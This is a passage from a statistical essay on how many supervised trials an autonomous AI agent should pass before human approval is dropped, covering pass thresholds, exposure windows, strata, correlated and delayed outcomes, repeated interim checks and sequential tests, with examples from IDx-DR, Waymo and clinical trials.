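Earlier laboratory results would have been a poor basis for setting the pass mark. An almost identical version of the system had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset, but in the trial, clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs, and the reference diagnosis came from images covering more than twice as much of the retina.

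A human baseline would also have led to a different threshold. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the same standard. All three figures are below the level the trial defined as unacceptable. The investigators say their targets instead reflected regulatory requirements and the number of people they expected to enrol.

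The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018. A Dutch study described in *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* found that its sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91%, depending on which grading standard was used to define disease. The choice of standard can therefore determine whether a system meets an 85% target.

### Why an average hides the worst failures

Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent in shadow mode at a Vietnamese bank, where it screened new customers for links to money laundering. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. If the two misses were not among those 27 cases, the agent was right 93% of the time. That would meet the 92% accuracy requirement in AIP's ladder, although the bank could be liable for either miss.

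A single incident rate has the same weakness. Two library agents might each make bad updates 0.5% of the time, which gives both a 95% chance of passing the 523-trial test. But all of the first agent's incidents could be failed builds that engineers notice at once, while one in five of the second agent's incidents silently installs a library containing malicious code.

The obvious remedy is a separate rule that any severe incident fails the agent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* uses mandatory checks of this kind, such as limits on permissions and data access, and no task score can offset a failed check. The rule is worth having, but it gives limited protection against rare incidents. The second library agent causes a severe incident in 0.1% of updates, so it has a 59% chance of getting through 523 trials without one. Having no severe incidents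 in 523 trials is compatible with a severe incident rate of up to 0.57%, which would mean nearly six in the next 1,000 updates.

IDx-DR detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so only one of the 25 people it missed was in that group. This is reassuring, but with so few people the 95% interval for this detection rate runs from 86.2% to 99.9%. When the investigators also used retinal scans to identify such disease, the system detected 47 of 51 people.

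Operators can add severe cases to a test, for instance by giving the library agent packages that contain known malicious code. This takes far less time than waiting for such packages to turn up in real work, and it measures how often the agent recognises the threat. It doesn't measure how often such packages appear in real work, so the operator has to estimate that separately and combine the two figures.

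### Actions that never qualify

Some people who design these controls think certain actions should require approval no matter how well the system scores. Taneja and Weber divide agents' actions into 33 classes and permanently require approval for 13 of them, including reading credentials, running code fetched from the internet, deploying software and deleting a repository. They argue that a clean record doesn't make an unrecoverable action recoverable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also permanently requires approval for irreversible actions with wide effects. It adds that ruling out a rare, severe failure may take more observations than a deployment could ever produce.

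The arithmetic often supports them. Suppose wrongly deleting a repository would cost $10 million and a person's approval costs $60. By the break-even calculation above, removing the approval step makes sense only if fewer than 0.0006% of the agent's deletions are wrong. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 500,000 trials without an error, or more than 9,000 years for an agent that deletes one repository a week.

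Supervised trials can't always produce the needed evidence safely. An engineer who allows a doubtful deletion may lose the repository, but blocking it would leave the engineer not knowing whether the deletion was a mistake. The operator can test deletions on copies, but then has to show that the agent behaves the same way with the originals.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) cites researchers who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. The paper itself is more permissive and proposes certificates that state how autonomously an agent may operate.

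The main objection to permanent bans is that they give up benefits. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), many agents never get beyond the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't characterise. Restricting what an agent may do can win approval, but the agent is then left with mostly narrow, procedural work. The paper suggests that agents could instead submit their plans for approval, so a person would stay involved without having to approve every step.

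IDx-DR shows how large the benefit of autonomy can be. People can lose their sight if a diagnosis is missed, but requiring a doctor's approval every time could also leave cases undiagnosed. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. If half of the people with retinopathy attended a perfect examination, doctors would find 500 of every 1,000 cases. A system with 87.2% sensitivity would find more if it examined at least 58% of people with retinopathy. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a later randomised trial in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

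The case for autonomy is much weaker when a person is available and the action is rare. Taneja and Weber had an agent install 53 software packages from their instructions. Their control interrupted the operator 170 times, and 25 of those interruptions, about one for every two packages, involved permanently restricted actions. Those 25 interruptions are a small burden for keeping credentials and remote code under human control, although the experiment didn't measure what useful work the restrictions might prevent elsewhere.

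A permanent restriction should also depend on how the action works in practice, not on its name. Deploying software is on Taneja and Weber's list, yet many companies can reverse a bad deployment in minutes. A company could make deletion recoverable too by keeping every deleted repository for 30 days. The agent would then need approval only for the final erasure, and the operator could set an ordinary threshold for the initial deletion.

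## Choosing the test window

Operators often set a test's length in days, as in "promote the agent after 30 days without an incident". An operator can learn little about the agent from this result without also knowing how much it did in those 30 days.

### From days to exposure

Suppose the library agent makes 40 updates in a quiet month and none causes an incident. An agent with an unacceptable 2% incident rate would have such a month 44.6% of the time, so the clean record is weak evidence that the agent is safe. In a busy month with 4,000 updates, an agent with that rate would cause about 80 incidents. Even an agent with a 0.1% rate would have no incidents that month only 1.8% of the time.

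The Poisson model converts exposure into evidence. It applies when incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, and it also works when exposure has no natural trials, as with hours of operation. If the rate is λ incidents per unit of exposure and the total exposure is T, the chance of exactly k incidents is

P(k) = e^(−λT)·(λT)^k / k!

For a clean record k is zero, which leaves e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT reaches 3.00, so at 95% confidence a clean record rules out any rate above 3.00/T:

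| Clean record | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 40 updates | 7.5% |
| 4,000 updates | 0.075% |
| 30 days of continuous operation | One incident every 10 days |

The exact binomial figure for 40 updates is 7.2%, and the two methods agree more closely as incidents become rarer. The 3.00 becomes 4.74 if the record contains one incident and 6.30 if it contains two.

Ignoring exposure can also make a trend look worse than it is, because a growing fleet of vehicles can produce more incidents without becoming more dangerous. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that monthly reports of incidents with autonomous vehicles rose very slightly over the years, while incidents per million miles fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the mileage covered only California, while the incidents also came from elsewhere.

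An operator can end a test after a fixed number of trials (a count window) or after a fixed time (a calendar window). The 523-trial test for the library agent would take 13 months at 40 updates a month, but four days at 4,000 a month. A count window guarantees the amount of evidence, but four days may not include a weekend, a major release or the end of a month. The operator can therefore require both 523 trials and at least one full month.

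### RAND's calculation for driverless cars

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a well-known calculation of this kind, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*. It estimates how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The times in the table assume 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, a larger fleet than any that existed then.

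| What the test would show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
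| The rate is below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The 275 million miles come from dividing 3.00 by the human death rate. This is a minimum because it assumes nobody dies. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles under the Poisson model.

Driving 11 billion miles gives an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement. The distance is so long because the improvement is small. If autonomous vehicles had a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers, they would have an 87% chance of passing a 580-million-mile test that allowed two deaths. Driving that far would still take RAND's fleet about 26 years.

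Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. Allowing for uncertainty in that rate would make the required distances even longer. They concluded that test driving alone could not show that vehicles were safe enough to release. They recommended adding simulations and pilot studies, and adapting regulations as evidence came in.

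Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that RAND's method leaves out anything the assessor knew before the road test. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the vehicle was 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death, compared with 476 million for one who was 10% confident. A later section explains when such prior knowledge can justify a shorter test.

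RAND's calculation also assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same throughout testing. Developers usually update their vehicles during that time, and a death would give them a strong reason to do so. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, note that redesigning a vehicle after a death could make the earlier data on deaths obsolete.

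### What driving data have added since

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven almost as far as RAND's minimum of 275 million miles. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its vehicles had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. But reaching RAND's minimum would count as proof only if nobody had died, and Waymo's main comparison groups fatal crashes with those that cause serious injuries.

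Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. With three incidents, the 3.00 in the Poisson bound becomes 7.75, so the data rule out a rate above 0.029 per million miles. The human rate is 0.21, about seven times that limit. The result is clear after far fewer miles than RAND's billions because serious crashes are more common than deaths and the difference is much larger than 20%.

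This comparison also depends on the estimate for human drivers. Waymo adjusts that estimate for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, but not for the time of day. It also doesn't adjust for unreported serious crashes, and doing so would make human drivers look worse. The five cities have little snow, so the results provide almost no evidence about driving in it.

Other studies mostly point the same way. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from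 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but in Austin Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers'.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that such comparisons require mileage figures, which not every operator publishes, so outsiders can make these comparisons only for some companies. Waymo collected most of its evidence after it began carrying passengers without a driver, so its record does not contradict RAND's conclusion about testing before release.

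### Each set of conditions needs its own evidence

The Austin result shows how a good average can hide a place where the system does worse. A member of a system safety mailing list once read a required mileage off one of RAND's graphs. Thomas (2016) replied, in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, that the miles had to be driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human drivers' miles. A test window for an agent must likewise contain the conditions in which the agent will act, in roughly the proportions in which they will occur.

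Rare conditions may not occur in the window. If the library agent's main package source fails twice a year on average, a 30-day window has an 85% chance of containing no failure. If none occurs, the operator would have to wait longer, stage a failure on a copy of the system, or keep requiring approval whenever the source is down.

To check coverage, the operator can divide trials into strata, which are groups with similar conditions, and assess each separately. For Waymo, each city could be a stratum. In Atlanta, its vehicles drove 8.6 million miles without a crash that caused serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no such crashes 15% of the time, so the Atlanta miles are not enough by themselves to rule out the human rate. In Austin, the vehicles drove 21.1 million miles without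 such a crash, which is just enough to rule it out.

### An example with two strata

Suppose the library agent makes 1,000 updates a quarter, of which 950 are routine and 50 are urgent security fixes. It causes an incident in 0.25% of routine updates but in 10% of urgent ones, which is five times the unacceptable rate. Its overall rate is 0.95 × 0.25% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.74%.

If the 523 trials match this mix, about 497 are routine and 26 are urgent. The agent has an 82% chance of passing with five incidents or fewer, even though urgent fixes cause two-thirds of its incidents. Looking at the urgent fixes separately would help, but there are too few to prove much. Even if all 26 went without incident, the true incident rate for urgent fixes could be as high as 10.9%.

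Each stratum therefore needs enough trials of its own. If the operator applies the 523-trial test to both, the routine updates will take about seven weeks and the urgent fixes more than two and a half years. Requiring only 149 clean urgent fixes would shorten that to about nine months, but more than half of agents at the target rate would wrongly fail. The sensible course is to promote the agent for routine updates after seven weeks and keep approving the urgent fixes.

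The operator could also replay old security fixes on a copy of the product, then weight the results by how common each kind of update is in normal work. Suppose the agent causes one incident in 200 routine updates and eight in 200 urgent fixes. The raw average is 2.25%, but if 95% of normal updates are routine and 5% are urgent, the estimated rate for normal work is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 4%, or 0.675%. That estimate is useful for planning a budget, but it does not make a 4% rate on urgent fixes acceptable.

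More strata give more detailed results but need more trials and create more chances for error. If an agent is at the unacceptable rate in ten strata, and each test has a 5% chance of passing it, the chance of at least one false promotion is 40%. The operator should define the strata before the test and separate only conditions that are likely to affect the incident rate.

Evidence from one setting can reduce the testing needed in another, but even a small doubt about whether the two are alike can add a lot of testing. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence could carry over from one city to another. In their example, the vehicle has driven the 69 million miles that the more confident assessor required, all in the first city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the vehicle, the vehicle needs no further miles to show that it matches human drivers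 there. If the assessor is 99% confident, the vehicle needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million more.

Waymo does not rely on mileage alone. Before entering a new area, it applies twelve criteria, described in its *Safe to Deploy*, and it acknowledges that each area brings new risks.

### Repeated work on one task

The cluster agent's protocol counts each queue problem as one trial, however often the agent works on it. Trials that are related but not identical are harder to count. Suppose the library agent updates 52 libraries, each in ten of the company's services. It has made 520 updates, but if a new version of a library breaks one service, it will probably break others too.

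Statisticians measure this loss of evidence with the design effect. Let m be the number of trials in each group and ρ the correlation between two outcomes in the same group, where 0 means the outcomes are unrelated and 1 means they are always the same. Each outcome adds its own variance to the total, plus a fraction ρ of that variance for each of the other m − 1 outcomes in its group. The variance of the observed incident rate is therefore larger than for independent trials by a factor of

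design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent trials that would be equally informative. For 520 updates in groups of ten, all without an incident:

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 520 | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 274 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 95 | 3.1% |
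| 1 | 10 | 52 | 5.6% |

If the correlation is 0.5, 520 clean updates are not enough to rule out the unacceptable 2% rate. The correlation cannot be estimated from a clean record, because there are no incidents to show whether they cluster. The operator can estimate it from earlier failures or, more cautiously, count each library as one trial.

Trials can be related even when they involve different tasks. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. Several similar inputs in a row may trigger the same fault, one failure may corrupt the program's internal state and cause the next, or conditions may get steadily harder.

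Salako and Zhao modelled dependence between runs with two unknowns, the chance that any run fails and the chance that a run fails if the one before it did. They calculated the strongest claim an assessor could defend given certain prior beliefs. In one example, a system that cannot be free of faults passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is sure that the runs are independent can claim with 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.0047%. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that failures cluster, that limit rises to 10%.

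The 10% figure is a worst case over all the beliefs the assessor has not ruled out, not an estimate of how often the system fails. But it shows how much the usual calculation can depend on assuming independence. A long clean run might mean that the system is reliable, that all the tests happened to be easy, or that nobody detected the failures. If the system has some faults, even a very reliable version would eventually fail, so after a long enough clean run the other explanations become more likely, and more clean tests can reduce the assessor's confidence.

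A few isolated failures can help, because they show that the outcomes are not all linked. Salako and Zhao also found that tests without failures do not eventually undermine confidence if the software might be completely free of faults, as a simple safety system for a nuclear reactor might be. An operator could hardly assume this of an agent built on a language model, so the operator needs evidence from outside the test that the test tasks are varied and resemble the real work.

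### Waiting for late outcomes

Some incidents come to light only after the test has ended. A library update may break the product within minutes, but engineers may not discover a security flaw for weeks. If the operator counts incidents on the day of the last update, the most recent trials will look better than they are.

Counting incidents too early can make the test much easier to pass. Suppose an agent causes incidents in 2% of updates, but the operator has discovered only half of them at the time of the count. The agent then appears to have a 1% rate, and its chance of passing the 523-trial test rises from 5% to 57.5%. Incidents that take longer to discover may also be worse, since an unnoticed flaw can do damage for longer.

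*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between making a decision and learning its true outcome the blind period. A bank may learn that a card payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains days or weeks later, and the outcome of a clinical prediction may take years to appear. Payment companies often wait at least 120 days before judging a fraud model. Solozobov notes that this is a rule of thumb with no known error rate.

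Early warning signs can help during the blind period but cannot replace the wait. Solozobov simulated delays of 30 to 180 days using about 590,000 transactions. Automatic checks detected every case in which the transactions had changed, but missed cases in which the transactions looked the same and different ones were fraudulent. The library agent's operator could face the same problem if an attacker hid malicious code in packages that looked normal.

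The protocol should set a follow-up period after each trial, and the operator should wait until the last one ends before deciding. The operator can choose the length of this period by checking how long engineers took to discover incidents in past updates. If they discovered 90% within 60 days, an agent with a true incident rate of 2% would appear to have a rate of 1.8% after a 60-day follow-up. It would then pass the 523-trial test 9.1% of the time instead of 5%. Extending the test to 582 trials, while still allowing at most five incidents, brings that chance back below 5%. At 1,000 updates a quarter, the trials would take about eight weeks and the whole test, including follow-up, nearly four months.

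## One planned look, and what repeated checking does to it

The library agent's test can run for months, and the operator will see incidents long before it ends. The pass rules so far assume that nobody acts on those early results. Under these rules, the operator lets the agent make 523 updates, counts the incidents once, and promotes the agent if there are five or fewer. This is a single-look design, meaning a test analysed once, at a sample size fixed in advance.

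### The case for looking once

A single-look test is simple to run and audit. Anyone who has the protocol and the record can count the incidents and recompute both error rates with the binomial sum. Those rates are exact if the trials are independent and the incident rate is steady. The stopping point is also fixed in advance, so the operator can't end the test during a lucky spell.

The drawback is that even an agent with no incidents in its first 400 updates has to complete the other 123. An agent at the unacceptable 2% rate has its sixth incident after 300 updates on average. It can no longer pass after that, so the operator can stop the test without changing either error rate. A pass can't be settled before update 518, and it is settled then only if the agent has had no incidents, since the last five updates can't produce six.

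People who plan a single look often don't stick to it. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) describes a survey of 40 cancer trials. The organisers of 34 had fixed the number of patients in advance, but 33 had analysed results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping early, 22 had no rule for it.

### Each extra look is another chance to pass

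Suppose the library agent's operator applies all six tests worked out earlier, from no incidents in 149 updates to at most five in 523, and promotes the agent the first time it passes one. Each test on its own would promote an agent with a 2% incident rate just under 5% of the time.

| Updates so far | Incidents allowed | Chance that a 2% agent has been promoted by now |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 4.9% |
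| 236 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 313 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 386 | 3 | 10.7% |
| 456 | 4 | 11.8% |
| 523 | 5 | 12.7% |

The chance of a false promotion is now about two and a half times what the operator intended. It's less than six times 5% because each look reuses the earlier data, so an agent that fails at 386 updates will probably fail again at 456. But each look gives a bad agent another chance to be promoted on a good run that later updates would have cancelled out.

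In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect for an experiment that compares two treatments. If the treatments are equally good, a single test at the usual 5% level will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. With five equally spaced looks at the growing data, the error rate rises to 14.2%, according to *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter in an online statistics textbook. With ten looks it is 19.4%, according to a table in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*. Pocock's table gives 53% for 1,000 looks and 100% if the looks never stop.

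These figures are for measurements that follow a normal distribution. The false-positive rate rises less for success-or-failure results, because small counts rarely allow a cutoff at exactly 5%. After 100 looks, it is 22.7% instead of 37.4%.

The problem also affects promotion rules for AI systems. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, simulated a rule that replaces a robot's control program when a new version seems better. In the simulation, the new version was no better, and the operator checked after every 100 attempts, up to 1,200. With a standard test at a nominal 5% error rate, the rule promoted the new version 16.1% of the time.

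Promoting a system at a high point also makes it look better than it is. In one of Yu's real training campaigns, a control program was promoted after succeeding in 63% of its attempts. The same program succeeded in 56.5% of 1,200 attempts in repeated evaluations.

### Starting the count again after a failure

Some operators instead promote the agent after N clean actions in a row, restarting the count whenever an action fails. Taneja and Weber's software works this way, with a default streak of ten. For an unacceptable incident rate of 5%, they derive a streak of 59, because an agent with that rate completes 59 actions without an incident only 4.85% of the time (0.95^59).

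That 4.85% applies to a single attempt, but the restart rule allows the agent as many attempts as it needs. An attempt ends at the first incident or after 59 clean actions. For an agent with a 5% incident rate, an attempt lasts 19.03 actions on average, and one attempt in 20.62 succeeds. The agent is therefore certain to complete the streak eventually, and doing so takes an average of 19.03 × 20.62, or about 392 actions.

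An operator can calculate the exact chance of promotion within any number of actions. Let F(n) be the chance that the agent has completed a streak by action n. F(n) is zero before action 59, and F(59) is 0.95^59. To complete its first streak at a later action n, the agent must have had no streak by action n − 60, then an incident, then 59 clean actions. This gives

F(n) = F(n − 1) + [1 − F(n − 60)] × 0.05 × 0.95^59

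The same calculation works for other incident rates:

| Actions so far | Promoted at a 1% rate | Promoted at a 5% rate | Promoted at a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 55.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 98.5% | 36.1% | 3.0% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 73.1% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 93.6% | 17.5% |

Under the restart rule, bad agents wait longer for promotion but are never rejected, and at 5% the wait is not very long. With the default streak of ten, an agent that gets a quarter of its actions wrong would be promoted after 67 actions on average.

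Taneja and Weber also give the figure of 392, as the number of human approvals required. At the pace of their experiment, that would take about 143 package installations. This figure is for an agent at the unacceptable rate, while an agent with a 1% rate needs only 81 actions on average. More seriously, the restarts remove the 95% confidence that 59 was meant to provide.

Restarting the count after each incident erases the evidence against the agent along with its progress, so the rule is less strict than it looks. When an operator checks one growing record instead, old incidents still count, and an agent well above the unacceptable rate becomes less and less likely to pass. Under the restart rule, even an agent with a 10% incident rate eventually passes, after about 5,000 actions on average.

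Rolling windows similarly drop old failures from the count. An agent that is wrong 15% of the time has about an 11% chance of meeting AIP's 92% accuracy requirement in any one window of 50 verdicts, and at least a 69% chance of meeting it at some point over 500 verdicts.

Weber and Taneja's other scheme checks one window after another, with no limit on the number of checks. Suppose each window has 20 outputs and the ceiling is 5% corrections. An agent whose work needs correction 10% of the time, twice the ceiling, has a 27% chance of meeting both numerical conditions at any one check. Over six windows, which allow three checks, it has a 61% chance of meeting them at least once. The scheme also requires a person to authorise the promotion, but that person would see a record that seems to qualify.

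Reliability engineers used the restart rule decades ago to test whether equipment such as power generators would start. In 1983, Hahn and Gage analysed a test that accepts a machine after a set number of successful starts in a row. *Some binary start-up demonstration tests and associated inferential methods* (Balakrishnan, Koutras and Milienos, 2013) describes later versions that also reject the machine after a set number of failures.

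An operator can fix the rule for agents in the same way. If the operator refuses promotion after the third incident, the agent has at most three attempts, and an agent with a 5% incident rate would still achieve a streak of 59 and be promoted 13.9% of the time. Requiring a streak of 80 lowers this to 4.9%, and an agent with a 1% incident rate passes 83% of the time. An ordinary test that allows two incidents in 124 actions does slightly better, passing the 1% agent 87% of the time with about the same chance of a false promotion. Under the 80-action streak rule, testing a 1% agent takes about 103 actions on average but can take up to 240.

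### A few scheduled looks

Pocock dealt with repeated checking by planning the looks in advance and demanding stronger evidence at each one, which statisticians call a group sequential design. With ten looks, a threshold of about 1% at each keeps the overall chance of a false finding at 5%. *Sequential Analysis* describes how the developers of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine planned five analyses of their trial and lowered the threshold at each one for this reason.

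The thresholds don't have to be equal. The operator can treat the 5% as a budget and decide in advance how much of it to spend by each look, which is known as error spending. Two patterns are common, and for three equally spaced looks their thresholds are:

| | First look | Second look | Third look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.05% | 1.4% | 4.5% |

Pocock's pattern gives a good agent a better chance of passing early. O'Brien and Fleming's pattern makes an early pass very difficult but keeps the final threshold close to the usual 5%, so the longest possible test is only slightly longer than a single-look test.

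Pocock illustrated the effect of a stricter threshold with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. Tumours shrank in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. Chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time, which would count as significant in a trial with a single look. With five planned looks, that probability would have to be below 1.58% at any given look to count, so Pocock called the difference interesting but inconclusive.

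For the library agent, the operator could look after 200, 400 and 630 updates. A Pocock-type budget allows a 2% agent to have a 2.2% chance of promotion by the first look, 3.7% by the second and 5% by the third. The operator then finds the most lenient pass mark that fits each limit:

1. After 200 updates, a 2% agent has no incidents 1.8% of the time, which fits the budget. Allowing one incident would raise the chance to 8.9%, so only a clean record passes.
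2. After 400 updates, allowing two incidents raises the chance of promotion so far to 2.7%. Allowing three would raise it to 5.1%, which is over the limit.
3. After 630 updates, allowing six incidents brings the total to 4.9%.

At each step, the operator adds only the records that did not pass at an earlier look. An O'Brien–Fleming budget leads to a different schedule, in which even a clean record is not enough after 200 updates:

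| Design | Passes at 200 | Passes at 400 | Passes at the end | False promotion at 2% | Passes at 0.5% | Average updates at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single look | No look | No look | 5 or fewer in 523 | 5.0% | 95.0% | 523 |
| Pocock-type | 0 | 2 or fewer | 6 or fewer in 630 | 4.9% | 96.3% | 394 |
| O'Brien–Fleming-type | Never | 2 or fewer | 6 or fewer in 600 | 4.9% | 96.8% | 465 |

With the Pocock-type schedule, an agent at the target rate has a 37% chance of passing at the first look and a 71% chance of passing by the second. But the test may take 630 updates instead of 523.

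More looks bring little further benefit. In Pocock's calculations for a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, a second look reduced the average number of patients by 22% when the difference was real. Five looks reduced the average by 31% but raised the maximum number of patients by 21%. Going from five looks to twenty reduced the average by only another 2 percentage points. An operator who wants the option to promote an agent after any action needs another kind of test, which the next section covers.

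Looks can also be moved. If the operator can't analyse the record until 230 updates instead of 200, they can use error spending to set new pass marks based on the actual number. In an example from *Sequential Analysis*, the first look comes after 76 observations instead of 66, and its threshold rises from 2.26% to 2.53%. But the reason for moving a look must have nothing to do with the results, since an operator who brings one forward because the record happens to be clean is again picking a lucky moment.

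Early looks save less when outcomes take a long time to appear. Pocock warned that in cancer trials more patients enter while the organisers wait for earlier results. At 1,000 updates a quarter, the library agent makes its 200th update after about 18 days. With a 60-day follow-up, the operator can't judge those 200 updates until day 78, when the agent has made more than 800. A clean record would still allow promotion about a month earlier than the single-look test, which would end around day 108, but it would not reduce the number of updates that engineers have to supervise.

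Somebody has to see the interim results, and seeing them can affect how that person handles the rest of the test. Pocock worried that doctors who saw a promising difference might leave the trial or stop treating both groups the same way. He suggested that a small committee watch the results and tell everyone else only when there was reason to stop. The library agent's operator could likewise give the running count to someone who does not decide which updates are incidents.

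### Stopping for harm and stopping for success

These limits on looking apply only to checks that could lead to promotion. An operator can check the record every day for signs of harm, and stop the test if any appear, without increasing the chance of a false promotion.

Looks at which the agent can only fail cannot raise the chance of a false promotion, because every promoted agent must still meet the original pass rule. These looks may lower that chance by stopping some bad agents that would have recovered and passed. This is true even if the operator had not planned to stop, for example after an unexpected outage.

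*Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* shows the same asymmetry in simulations of experiments that compare two versions of a product. Stopping as soon as an ordinary test found a difference raised the rate of false findings from 5% to more than 8% with two looks and more than 11% with four. Stopping only when a difference looked unlikely kept the rate below 5%, but the experiments missed many more real differences.

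Stopping a qualification test early because of bad results leads to more wrongful refusals. The most cautious rule would stop the library agent at its first incident. The 523-update test would then allow no incidents, and an agent at the 0.5% target would pass only 7.3% of the time instead of 95%.

A milder rule costs far less. Suppose the operator uses the Pocock-type schedule above and also refuses any agent with four or more incidents in its first 200 updates:

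| | Without the harm rule | With the harm rule |
|---|---|---|
| False promotion at 2% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Wrongful refusal at 0.5% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| 2% agents refused after 200 updates | None | 57% |

More than half of the 2% agents are now out of the test after 200 updates, and wrongful refusals remain below the 5% limit. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes how trial planners often set a separate limit for errors like wrongful refusals and divide it among the looks in the same way.

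Making the pass marks more lenient because false promotions fell slightly, from 4.9% to 4.7%, would be safe only if the operator always obeyed the harm rule. If four incidents in the first 200 updates all had innocent-looking explanations, the operator might be tempted to let the agent continue. Setting the pass marks as if the harm rule did not exist keeps the chance of a false promotion below 5% whether or not the operator obeys it. Statisticians call such a harm rule non-binding, and non-binding rules are the default in Stata's *gsbounds*, a command for planning these tests.

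The argument also depends on the refusal standing. If an operator clears the record and starts the same test again, the agent gets unlimited chances, just as it does under the restart rule.

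## Checking continuously without losing the guarantee

An operator who wants to be able to promote the library agent after any update needs a pass rule that allows for constant checking. Wald (1945) published one, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. He had developed it to make industrial quality control more efficient. After every trial, the test compares the probability of the record at the target rate with its probability at the unacceptable rate.

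### One incident cancels 91 clean updates

A clean update has a probability of 0.995 if the agent is at the 0.5% target, and 0.98 if it is at the unacceptable 2%. It is therefore 0.995/0.98, or 1.0153, times as probable at the target. A bad update has probabilities of 0.005 and 0.02, so it is only a quarter as probable at the target. The product of these ratios over the whole record is the evidence for the target rate. After n updates with k incidents, it is

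E = (0.995/0.98)^(n − k) × (0.005/0.02)^k

Taking logarithms turns the product into a running total:

ln E = 0.0152·(n − k) − 1.386·k

Each clean update adds 0.0152 and each incident subtracts 1.386, so one incident cancels about 91 clean updates.

The evidence starts at 1. The operator promotes the agent if it reaches 20, refuses the agent if it falls to 1/20, and otherwise keeps testing. The logarithm of 20 is 2.996, so an agent with no incidents passes after 198 updates. The operator can work out the rest of the rule before the test begins:

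| Incidents so far | Promote at update | Refuse if the latest incident came by update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 198 | Never |
| 1 | 290 | Never |
| 2 | 382 | Never |
| 3 | 475 | 79 |
| 4 | 567 | 171 |
| 5 | 659 | 264 |
| 6 | 751 | 356 |

A test that allows no incidents and checks the record only once needs 149 updates to rule out a 2% incident rate. Being able to check the record at any time requires another 49.

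### How long the test takes

The test's average length follows from the average change in the running total. For an agent at the target, the total rises by 0.995 × 0.0152 − 0.005 × 1.386, or about 0.0082 per update. For an agent at 2%, it falls by about 0.0128 per update. If the test always ended exactly on one of its limits, with a 5% chance of each error, the final total would average 2.7 toward the correct limit. Dividing 2.7 by the average change gives about 330 updates for the target agent and 210 for the 2% agent.

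These figures are slightly too low because an incident moves the total so far that it usually overshoots the refusal limit. An exact calculation gives 343 and 249. The table compares them with the test that allows five incidents in 523 updates, assuming that the operator ends that test as soon as its result is certain:

| | Single look | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| False promotion at 2% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
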